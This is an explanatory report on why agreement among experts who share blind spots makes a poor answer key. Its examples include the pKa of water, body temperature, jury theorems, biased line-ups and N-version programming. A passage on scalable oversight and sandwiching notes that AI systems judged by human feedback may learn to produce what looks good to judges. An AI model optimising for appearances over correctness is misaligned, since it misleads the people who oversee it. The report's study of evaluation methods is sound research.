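# Expert consensus as a proxy for correctness when experts share blind spots

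## What does it mean to treat expert agreement as the right answer?

Researchers who test AI systems on hard questions mark the responses against an answer key, which lists the answer the test counts as correct for each question. Ideally the key matches the ground truth, the answer that is in fact correct, whether or not anyone knows it. In a specialist field the ground truth is often hard to look up, so test makers commonly hire several experts, have them work separately, and use the answer they agree on. This is mostly sensible, because people who reach the same answer independently are probably right. But if the experts all make the same mistake, the key counts that mistake as correct.

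Suppose a test maker asks two organic chemists, at different universities, for the pKa of water at 25 °C. The pKa measures an acid's strength, or how readily it gives up a proton. A lower pKa means a stronger acid, and each unit is a factor of ten. Both chemists answer 15.74 without seeing the other's answer. What does their agreement show?

The pKa of water is 14.00, and expert agreement on 15.74 doesn't make that value correct. Silverstein and Heller (2017) explain the calculation in *pKa Values in the Undergraduate Curriculum*. A few water molecules split into a hydrogen ion and a hydroxide ion, each present at 10⁻⁷ moles per litre. Multiplying the two concentrations gives 10⁻¹⁴, whose negative logarithm is 14.00. To reach 15.74, a chemist also divides by the concentration of water in water, 55.33 moles per litre, which gives 1.81 × 10⁻¹⁶. For the other acids in a pKa table, chemists count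 the solvent as 1 instead of dividing by its concentration, so 15.74 isn't comparable with the other values.

Methanol has a pKa of 15.54, so a student who trusts the table's value of 15.74 for water will conclude that methanol is the slightly stronger acid. The usual authority for that conclusion is a 1960 paper by the chemists Ballinger and Long. But they had measured the reaction between the two, and their equilibrium constant of 34.6 indicated that water is much the stronger acid. Silverstein and Heller point out that Ballinger and Long used 14.00 to calculate methanol's pKa, then compared the result with 15.74 for water.

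The two chemists in the example probably learned the number from a book. Silverstein and Heller found that almost all organic chemistry textbooks print it, but only one of 16 recent first-year textbooks did. Ten of the others left water out of the table, and five gave 14. *The pKa Values of Water in Water* (Togni, 2024) lists nine textbooks from an office shelf. Five of them, including a 2022 edition, give a value between 15.5 and 15.8. The match is therefore decent evidence about what organic chemists read, but much weaker evidence about water than it appears to be.

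The answer 15.74 for the pKa of water is a shared error, one that many experts make on the same question for a common reason. If one of the chemists had typed 17.54 by accident, that would have been a separate error, one made for reasons that do not affect the others. A test maker who adopts 15.74 has a wrong key, meaning an answer key that differs from the ground truth. A misconception question is one on which most experts would give the same wrong answer, and the pKa of water looks like one for organic chemists. On an ordinary question, the experts' most common answer is right and their errors are separate.

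In this report, a group of experts' blind spot is a set of questions about their subject on which they are prone to the same error. Education researchers, however, use "expert blind spot" to mean that experts misjudge what learners find hard. A mathematician who can't see why beginners struggle with algebraic notation has that kind of blind spot, but may know the algebra perfectly.

### Reliability and validity

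Test designers describe the gap between agreement and accuracy by distinguishing reliability from validity. Reliability is the consistency of results across repeated measurements. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of those results. A test can be highly reliable and still have little validity. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), gives an incorrect answer key as an example of systematic error, which lowers validity without affecting reliability. Candidates who retook a test marked with such a key would get much the same score, but some of their points would be for wrong answers.

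Physical measurement has the same distinction under other names. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, uses *measurement precision* for how closely repeated measurements agree with one another and *measurement trueness* for how closely the average of infinitely many measurements would agree with a reference value. Precision can be calculated from the readings alone, but trueness also requires the reference value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is precise, and its owner could weigh themselves a thousand times without finding the error. Putting a known weight on the scale would reveal it at once.

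A line of algebra shows why. For a question with a numerical answer, write the answer of expert *i* as

X*ᵢ* = T + S + E*ᵢ*

where T is the ground truth, S the shared error and E*ᵢ* that expert's separate error. Now compare two experts by subtracting one answer from the other. T and S both cancel, and what remains is E₁ − E₂. Any measure of how well the experts agree therefore depends only on their separate errors. It would come out the same if S were zero or enormous. Averaging doesn't help either: if the separate errors balance out, the average of more and more experts settles on T + S. For the organic chemists T is 14.00 and S is 1.74, and a thousand of them would give a very stable 15.74. On a multiple-choice question there is nothing to subtract, but the logic carries over, with S as a wrong option that everyone finds attractive.

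Doctors and patients tend to give 37.0 °C as normal body temperature, a figure that goes back largely to the nineteenth-century physician Carl Wunderlich. *One size does not fit all*, a study of healthy volunteers, found a mean oral temperature of 36.1 °C, and the other studies and reviews it lists, apart from Wunderlich's, put the mean between 36.0 and 36.8 °C. The old figure has persisted despite 35 years of contrary research. It does some harm, because a doctor who starts from 37.0 °C will miss fevers in people who normally run cooler. Polling more doctors would not have corrected the figure, but measuring temperatures did, at least in the research literature.

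### What keeping experts apart achieves

As a safeguard, test makers usually recruit experts independently and keep them from conferring. A validator, an expert who answers or checks a question written by another expert, then works without seeing the author's answer. This stops validators from copying the author and junior validators from deferring to senior ones. If two experts give the same answer under these conditions, at least neither got it from the other.

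Experts who never confer may still have learned the same answer from the same source. Their judgments are procedurally independent if they didn't confer, but statistically independent only if learning that one expert is wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one is. Test makers can keep experts from conferring, but statistical independence depends on the experts' earlier training, including which lectures they heard and which tables they memorized. If one organic chemist believes the pKa of water is 15.74, the next one probably does too.

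According to the philosopher Zach Barnett in *Belief Dependence*, when someone could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief carries only as much weight as one of their beliefs alone. Someone who knew that both chemists had learned from the standard organic textbooks could have predicted the answer "15.74" before either of them replied, so the second reply would have added almost nothing. In most real cases, agreement can't be predicted with certainty, so the second expert usually adds something. The next section uses probability to work out how much.

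Experts can also share a source of agreement other than a textbook. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a five-parameter mathematical model of the correlation between judges, and a large part of that correlation comes from the cues the judges rely on. If two symptoms usually occur together, a doctor who relies on one and a doctor who relies on the other will tend to reach the same diagnosis, right or wrong, even if they have never met or shared a teacher.

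A test maker could expose more shared blind spots by varying the experts' backgrounds than by separating the experts more strictly. For example, there is a fair chance that an organic chemist and someone who teaches first-year chemistry would answer the water question differently. The test maker still wouldn't know which answer is right, but would know that the question needs to be resolved.

### Why agreement became the usual key

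It is reasonable for test makers to rely on experts, because for many questions they have no easier way to check answers. In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), an essay written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra contrasts the board game Go with "fuzzy" tasks such as giving health advice. No simple procedure can determine whether a piece of health advice is good. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can improve far beyond its makers and its score will reflect the improvement, even if top players could not recognize its moves as good. Mathematics increasingly has a similar check. Anthropic, for example, has published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step.

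Sometimes an answer could be checked directly, but the check would take too much time or money. A hospital could follow patients for ten years to learn whose diagnosis was right, and a chemist could run the experiment instead of answering from memory. Nobody does this for several hundred test questions. Even experiments need interpreting, as Ballinger and Long's did. A single author makes slips, and they can be hard to spot. As *Miskey Cues*, a note for test analysts, warns, "a garbled or misaligned key looks just as valid as a correct key." In a few hours, a second expert who answers from scratch can validate the key and will catch many such slips.

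Test makers often use an agreement filter, a rule that keeps a question only if the expert validators' answers match the answer key. The filter removes different kinds of questions, because experts fail to match the key for different reasons.

Experts sometimes make mistakes, and they give inconsistent judgments when they see the same case twice. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) studied this pattern case by case in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*. Because of this inconsistency, two experts will sometimes disagree without any real difference of opinion. In these cases, the question is sound, and a second look usually corrects the answer.

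In other cases the question is ambiguous. If two careful doctors are asked for a healthy adult's average temperature but not told where the thermometer goes, they can give different answers and both be right, since a reading from the mouth or armpit is 0.3 to 0.6 °C lower than a rectal one. The question's author needs to rewrite it, because the doctors can't fix the ambiguity by trying harder.

Sometimes experts understand the question, have thought about it, and still disagree. Chemists as a whole are divided in this way over the pKa of water. Contributors to the *Journal of Chemical Education* have been arguing about it since 1986, and Neils, Silverstein and Schaertel (2023), in *H2O(aq) Does Not Exist*, describe the validity of the higher value as "fiercely debated". In such cases, answering more carefully or improving the wording won't make the experts' answers match.

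A count of matches lumps these together. It also makes the result depend on which experts are hired as validators. If they come from across chemistry, the water question looks contested and the filter will probably drop it. A panel of only organic chemists would make it seem settled, and it would enter the test with 15.74 as the correct answer.

### Sandwiching, and the need for a key from outside

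Researchers use answer keys to rank AI systems, and also to study scalable oversight, which means methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Someone who cannot solve a problem has trouble marking a solution to it, and may prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Researchers have proposed ways around this, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, but it is hard to find out whether a proposal works before anyone has to depend on it.

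Ajeya Cotra suggested an experiment called sandwiching, in which non-experts, helped by an AI system, try to reach answers that experts then check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set it out as a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task at which the AI system is more capable than a typical person and less capable than an expert. The system's ability is the filling in the sandwich.
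2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the system. They can question it, cross-examine it or retrain it. They cannot consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the system now performs well.
4. The experts come in for the first time and judge whether the non-experts succeeded.

If they did not, the researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle. They hope to develop a method reliable enough that people can skip the last step, because no expert will be able to carry it out once the system is sufficiently capable.

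Until then, the last step has to come from outside. By the end of step 3, the non-experts have the system's answers and their own confidence in them. The experiment tests whether that confidence is justified, so using it as the measure would be circular. Introducing expert answers earlier would also spoil the experiment, because the non-experts could then succeed by copying. In the discussion under the essay, Cotra endorsed a strict rule that no expert data should be used in training.

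The outside verdict can come from an answer key instead of live experts. In their trial, Bowman and colleagues scored participants against the existing keys to multiple-choice questions. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question. They acknowledge that this departs from the design, because someone overseeing a system on an open question isn't told the answer afterwards. With or without live experts, something has to serve as the ground truth. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on how well people can supervise the system.

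Treating expert agreement as the right answer gives correct grades only where the experts are right. A commenter on Cotra's essay worried that a project judged entirely by human feedback would reward whatever looks good to people, and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. The same problem applies to experts, who have their own ideas of what looks good. Suppose a group of non-experts, after questioning the system patiently, concludes that the pKa of water is 14.00. This would be a small case of beyond-expert performance, which means being right on questions that the available experts get wrong or cannot answer. Two organic chemists independently mark the answer wrong. A second group, which let the system repeat the textbook figure, is marked correct.

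## How much does agreement prove when experts share errors?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, devised a jury theorem about groups that choose by majority between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that voters are competent, meaning each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that their errors are statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

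If three experts are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. This rises to 84% with five experts, 92% with 11, and 98% with 25. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if each of 100,000 voters is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. They don't believe this of any real electorate and use the figure to argue that something is wrong with the assumptions.

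Unanimity looks even better under the same assumptions. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) gives a formula that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used for witnesses. Suppose an event was as likely as not beforehand, each witness is right with probability *p*, *m* witnesses affirm the event and *n* deny it. The probability that it happened is

*p*^(*m*−*n*) / (*p*^(*m*−*n*) + (1 − *p*)^(*m*−*n*))

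If three witnesses who are each right 70% of the time all agree, the probability that they are correct is 93%. It rises to 98.6% with five witnesses and 99.98% with ten. Only the margin matters, so a vote of 10 to 0 is as strong evidence as a vote of 110 to 100.

All of this depends on the experts' judgments being independent, and keeping the experts apart doesn't guarantee that. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government asking its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent. The advisers never confer, but they use the same theories to interpret the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. As a result, the advisers are likely to be wrong together.

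### The effective number of experts

A common way to express the damage is to ask how many truly independent experts would be worth as much as the panel at hand. Write ρ for the correlation between two experts' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/*n*. With correlated errors the variance is larger, σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, because each expert's error also moves with those of the *n* − 1 others. Setting this equal to the variance for some smaller number of independent experts, and solving for that number, gives

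effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

According to Broomell and Budescu, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived their equivalent number in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* by comparing a decision maker who consults equally correlated experts with one who consults independent experts. They asked when the two would be left with the same uncertainty.

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. With a hundred experts, it is about 3.26. A test maker who goes from ten to a hundred pays ten times as much to gain roughly half an effective expert. At this correlation, no panel can exceed an effective number of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper about panels of AI judges, gives a rearranged formula that makes the reason easier to see: 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).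 As *n* grows, (1 − ρ)/*n* approaches zero, leaving only ρ in the denominator.

Even a moderate correlation between experts' errors can make many judges equivalent to only a few independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven families a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between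 the majority's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli let them use the correct labels.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% we would expect if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the thousand pairs, whereas independence predicts fewer than one.

These figures rely on an answer key that was itself based on agreement, because Kohli took as correct whatever most of 100 human annotators had answered. That may be fine for everyday sentences, since what most readers take a sentence to imply is close to what it does imply. But Kohli also reports effective numbers for the human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, and these are inflated because any mistake that most annotators shared was counted as correct.

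A simulation avoids that difficulty, because its designer knows the ground truth. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about one question in twenty million. The simulation then linked the advisers by correlating hidden scores that partly determine who is right. At a correlation of 0.2, the whole panel was wrong on about one question in 2,000, and at 0.5, on about one in 66. Someone who saw only the 14 matching answers could not tell those questions from the ones the whole panel got right.

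A serious limitation of the effective number is that it measures how much the panel's average or vote share fluctuates, not how often the panel's verdict is wrong. Experts' errors can be correlated because some questions are harder than others, even if most experts get each one right. In that case, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the majority verdict still converges on the truth as the panel grows, only more slowly. The majority fails in the long run only on questions where shared influences make a typical expert more likely to be wrong than right.

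### Where a growing panel ends up

Dietrich and Spiekermann revised Condorcet's jury theorem to use an expert's probability of being right on a particular problem, given the evidence, theories and circumstances the experts share, instead of the expert's general competence. That probability is above one half on an easy problem and below one half on a difficult one. Once the shared influences are held fixed, the experts' remaining errors are independent, so Condorcet's reasoning applies to each problem separately. As the number of experts grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on an easy problem and almost certain to be wrong on a difficult one.

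As the number of experts grows, the majority's accuracy over many problems therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which experts do no better or worse than chance. If the economic advisers find 80% of their problems easy and 20% difficult, adding advisers moves the majority's accuracy towards 80% rather than 100%.

The theorem also explains why Condorcet's assumptions of competence and independence seem so reasonable when read separately. Economists are surely right more often than not across all the yes-or-no questions they are asked. Their errors are also plausibly independent once you fix everything that influences them all. But the first claim covers all the questions together, and fixing the shared influences means looking at one question at a time, including those where the evidence misleads everybody and the economists aren't competent. The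 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and an expert's excellent general record doesn't resolve it.

A larger panel can even do worse. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half the problems are easy, and each voter is right on them with probability 0.99. The other half are slightly misleading, and each voter is right on them with probability 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority of a huge panel is right on all the easy problems and wrong on all the misleading ones, so its accuracy is 50%. The decline takes thousands of voters because 0.49 is so close to 0.5, and no test maker will hire that many. Still, the example shows that good average accuracy among voters doesn't guarantee that adding more of them will help.

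Dietrich and Spiekermann require a "tendency to competence" for larger panels to do at least as well as smaller ones. This means that an expert's chance of being right must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. In the example, 0.49 comes up half the time and 0.51 never does, so the condition fails. Convergence on the share of easy problems doesn't need this condition, because it follows from the law of large numbers alone.

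If each voter is instead right with probability 1 on the easy half and 0.51 on the other half, the correlation between two voters' errors is still 0.325 to three decimal places, so the effective number is the same for any size of panel. But the majority of a very large panel is now right on every question. A test maker who knew the correlation exactly therefore couldn't tell whether such a majority would be right on 50% of the questions or all of them.

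Evidence can also mislead people who interpret it perfectly. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror examines the same hair, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, but the hair misleads the ideal observer too. The chance of a correct verdict therefore converges on the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. The textbook table plays much the same role for the organic chemists as the hair does for the jurors.

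Shared errors limit how accurate a panel can become, and the limit depends on the panel. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates this limit using correlations between pairs of openly available models from different families. If each agent alone is right 80% of the time, an infinitely large committee with correlations in the measured range would still be wrong in 4% to 18% of cases, which is 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate. At the upper end of that range, the committee would be only slightly more accurate than one agent.

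Most test questions have more than two options, and the correct one doesn't need more than half the votes to be the most common answer. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports that Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that experts only have to be likelier to choose the correct option than each wrong one. If 40% of chemists would pick the right answer and 20% would pick each of three wrong ones, a large panel's most common answer will be right, even though most chemists would be wrong. The most common answer will be wrong only if experts favour one particular wrong option over the right one.

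### A panel facing misconception questions

A hypothetical test with four options per question shows the difference between a majority and a unanimous panel. On 90% of the questions, the ordinary ones, each expert independently picks the right answer with probability 0.85 and each of the three wrong options with probability 0.05. On the other 10%, the misconception questions, each expert picks the same wrong option with probability 0.95 and the right one with probability 0.05. These numbers are for illustration and are not estimates for any real field.

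A single expert is right on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 77% of the questions. We can then add a second expert and consider only the questions on which the two agree.

- On an ordinary question, both are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. They share a wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075, because there are three wrong options they could both land on.
- On a misconception question, both choose the popular wrong answer with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, and both are right with probability 0.05² = 0.0025.

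Weighting these by 90% and 10%, the experts agree on the right answer on 65.05% of all questions and on a wrong answer on 9.70%. When they agree, they are therefore right 0.6505 / 0.7475 = 87% of the time. Replacing the squares with higher powers gives the figures for larger panels. For every 10,000 questions, they come out like this:

| Experts | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
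|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,700 | 2,300 | 77% |
| 2 | 6,505 | 970 | 87% |
| 5 | 3,993 | 774 | 84% |
| 10 | 1,772 | 599 | 75% |
| 20 | 349 | 358 | 49% |

The second expert provides nearly all the benefit of requiring agreement. One expert gives 2,300 wrong answers, of which 1,350 are separate errors on ordinary questions and 950 come from misconceptions. Requiring a second expert to agree cuts the separate errors to about 70, but cuts the errors from misconceptions only to about 900. Each further expert has few separate errors left to catch and mostly removes questions that the others answered correctly, because an expert gets an ordinary question wrong 15% of the time and avoids the misconception only 5% of the time.

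Odds make the pattern plain. Before anyone answers, the odds that a question is ordinary are nine to one. Each expert who joins a unanimous panel multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.95, which is about 0.89. Once the panel has more than a few members, the odds that its unanimous answer is right are very nearly

9 × (0.85/0.95)*ⁿ*

The odds that a unanimous answer is right fall below even at 20 experts and keep falling. With 50, only about 3% of unanimous answers would be right. Unanimity is then a warning, because experts in this example answer most alike on the misconception questions, so a question that gets a unanimous answer is probably one of those.

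Large panels can still be useful, because the most common answer behaves quite differently from a unanimous one. With five experts, the most common answer is right on 89% of all questions. From about ten experts onwards it stays at 90%, the share of questions that are ordinary. The most common answer improves with size even though these experts don't satisfy the tendency to competence, since they are right with probability 0.05 on a tenth of the questions and with probability 0.95 on none. So the condition is not necessary for improvement, though it is sufficient.

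The two results fit together because 20 experts are unanimous on only 7% of the questions. On the other 93%, their most common answer is right 93% of the time. A single dissenter makes a surprising difference. The most common answer is right 77% of the time when 19 of the 20 agree, 92% when 18 agree, and 97% when 17 agree. Seventeen is also the number of experts you'd expect to be right, since each is right 85% of the time. Under Laplace's formula, dissent could only have lowered the probability that the answer is right.

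The correlation between these experts' errors is 0.325, the same as in both versions of the two-option example. The long-run accuracies of the three panels are 50%, 100% and 90%.

The reversal happens only if experts are more likely to fall for the misconception than they are to pick the right answer on an ordinary question. Suppose they fall for the misconception with probability 0.75 instead of 0.95, and otherwise pick the right answer. Each additional expert then multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.75, which is greater than one, so unanimous answers become more reliable as the panel grows. They are right 91% of the time with two experts, 94% with five, 97% with ten and 99% with 20. If the two probabilities are equal, at 0.85, unanimous answers are right about 90% of the time whatever the size of the panel.

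A large panel's most common answer does not benefit in this way. At 0.75, the misconception still beats the right answer on its own question by three to one, so the panel picks it and remains right on only 90% of the test. The most common answer is wrong whenever a wrong option is more popular than the right one *on the same question*. Unanimity counts against an answer only if that wrong option is also more popular than right answers are *on other questions*.

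Making the ordinary questions easier has a similar effect to weakening the misconception. If experts were right on ordinary questions with probability 0.98, and misconceptions kept their full pull of 0.95, then 20 unanimous experts would be right 94% of the time instead of 49%. But they would still unanimously endorse the same 358 wrong answers in every 10,000 questions, and those would be harder to notice among about 6,000 right ones.

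### When witnesses agree too well

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a reversal of this kind in police line-ups. Their paper begins with a trial at which 13 witnesses identify the defendant. Laplace's formula would put the defendant's guilt beyond serious doubt. Gunn and colleagues add a small chance that the line-up was flawed, perhaps because the suspect was the only person in it who fitted the description, or because an officer hinted at whom to choose.

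Gunn and colleagues assume that the suspect is guilty with probability 50% before any witness looks. In a fair line-up, a witness identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.52, a rate that comes from an experiment with simulated crimes, and an innocent suspect with probability 0.133. In the same experiment, 80% of witnesses picked somebody when the culprit was absent, and Gunn and colleagues divided that 80% evenly among the six people in the line-up to get 0.133. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, and that in those each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, guilty or not.

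The probability that two witnesses both identify the suspect is 0.99 × 0.52² + 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.276 if the suspect is guilty, and 0.99 × 0.133² + 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.026 if the suspect is innocent. Since guilt and innocence started out equally likely, the probability of guilt is 0.276 / (0.276 + 0.026), or about 91%. Three unanimous witnesses raise it to 94%, the maximum for any number of unanimous witnesses. A fourth lowers it to 92%, ten leave it at 59%, and the 13 witnesses at the trial leave it at 52%.

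Honest eyewitnesses often fail to identify a guilty person. Thirteen of them would all pick out the guilty person in only about 2 of every 10,000 fair line-ups, compared with about a quarter of biased ones. Biased line-ups are rare, but when all 13 witnesses agree, bias is by far the likelier explanation.

If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five agreeing witnesses and is slightly lower with ten (97.7%) than with three (98.3%). Few juries would treat those probabilities differently. But Gunn and colleagues suspect that bias rates below 1% are too optimistic for real line-ups, so the effect may be larger in practice.

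Gunn and colleagues also connect their result to a rule in the Talmud. If all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, the court had to acquit. Gunn and colleagues modelled the judges with error rates from research on modern juries, plus a small chance of biased proceedings, and found that excluding unanimous verdicts would have substantially reduced wrongful convictions. They concede that their results are unlikely to be exactly right, partly because the judges talked to one another. The rule also has a different rationale in the passage they quote, which is that sentencing had to wait until the next day in the hope that somebody would find new points for the defence. So even if the statistics justify the rule, they may not be why it was adopted.

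Sometimes a hidden failure only limits how high confidence can rise. Cryptographers use a test that lets a composite number pass as prime with probability at most one quarter, and they repeat it until the chance of an error is below 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray change to one bit in the computer's memory could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Repeating the test on the same machine can't reduce the chance of an error below that figure, because every repetition would run the same faulty code.

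Unanimity can be more or less misleading in an expert panel than in a line-up. A biased line-up contains no information about guilt, so a long run of identifications can at worst return the probability of guilt to its starting point of 50%. A misconception, however, leads experts away from the truth. In the example with four options, the probability that the unanimous answer is right falls below 50% and continues towards zero as more experts agree.

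The decline is much slower for experts, however. Witnesses identify a guilty suspect only 52% of the time in a fair line-up, against 90% in a biased one, so each further identification multiplies the odds that the line-up was fair by about 0.58. The corresponding factor for the experts is 0.89. If experts rarely make mistakes on ordinary questions, further agreement may never start to count against them.

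The line-up model also treats every line-up as either perfectly fair or heavily biased, and assumes that a biased one affects all its witnesses equally. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real bias comes in degrees, but say they lacked the data to model more than two levels. Experts vary more than the model's witnesses. Some chemists, for example, learned the pKa of water from a book that gives 14, and a large enough panel would probably include one of them. If the shared influence weakens the experts' judgment without pointing them to the wrong answer, confidence falls for a while and then recovers. Gunn and colleagues describe this for a laboratory test that becomes less accurate but not useless, where enough results still settle the question.

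People who hire two or three validators don't need to worry that they agree too well. In the line-up model with 1% bias, confidence is still rising at three witnesses. In the example with four options, the chance that an agreed answer is correct peaks at 87.0% with two experts and falls only to 86.5% with three. The larger problem in that example is that about 13% of agreed answers are wrong. Nearly all of these are misconceptions, and adding a third matching answer does almost nothing to identify them.

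## How do separately trained experts come to make the same mistake?

From the late 1970s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately. A computer would run every version and accept the output most of them gave. They called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Some engineers also wanted to test software this way, because finding the correct outputs by hand takes a lot of work. They would run two versions on many cases and count an output as correct if both produced it. Two early experiments did this, so they could have missed any mistake that both versions made.

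Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could use any reference books but were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't weed out faults that many programs shared.

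They ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

If two programs fail independently, the chance that both fail on a given input is the product of their failure rates. Out of a million inputs, one Virginia program failed on 2,297 and one Irvine program on 936, so independent failures would have coincided about twice. The two programs actually failed together on 325 inputs. Across all 27 programs, independence would have led to two or more failing together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but the actual number was 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

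### Why the programs failed together

Some of the students made the same mistake in geometry. The program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding gave the wrong result. Knight and Leveson attributed the faults to a poor grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

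Hard parts of a problem tend to be hard for everybody. When Knight and Leveson asked students who had independently written programs to the same specification which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. About half the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be partly because compilers and testing catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. Similarly, keeping only the answers that experts agree on removes individual slips from an answer key more easily than shared misconceptions.

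Recruiting from a second university did not prevent this. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. A numerical analyst would probably have avoided the cosine mistake, so recruiting from a different specialism might have helped.

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several former students objected that a more disciplined way of writing the programs would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point to a NASA-led experiment that used a method close to the one the critics recommended. The 20 programs it produced at four universities didn't fail independently either.

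Another of the critics' objections matters more for answer keys. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. This was reasonable because a voting system with no majority has still failed. But two validators who give different wrong answers don't agree, so an agreement filter would drop the question. The figure of 1,255 therefore overstates how many wrong outputs would have passed such a filter.

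In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages. The Shape of Code compares the results, leaving out 21 programs that failed the acceptance test:

| Who wrote the programs | Language | Joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
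| AI agents | Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents | Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents | Rust | 6 | 424 |

Joint failures were about as common in one language as in another. All the programs in both experiments came from the same specification, and people have often suggested that this contributes to shared mistakes. The blog's author knows of no published study that tests the idea.

### Errors that teachers pass on

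The students' faults came from gaps in their knowledge. Experts can also share a mistake because they learned it, as the organic chemists did with the pKa of water. Another well-documented example is psychologists' misunderstanding of the p-value, which they constantly use to report experimental results.

Suppose a psychologist treats one group of people, leaves another untreated, and finds a difference between them. The null hypothesis is that the treatment does nothing. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant, and reject the null hypothesis, when the p-value is below 0.05.

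In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) described an experiment with a p-value of 0.01 to psychologists at German universities and asked them to mark six statements about the result's meaning true or false. All six were false. One was that if you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that you are making the wrong decision. It is easy to believe, wrongly, that this probability is 1%.

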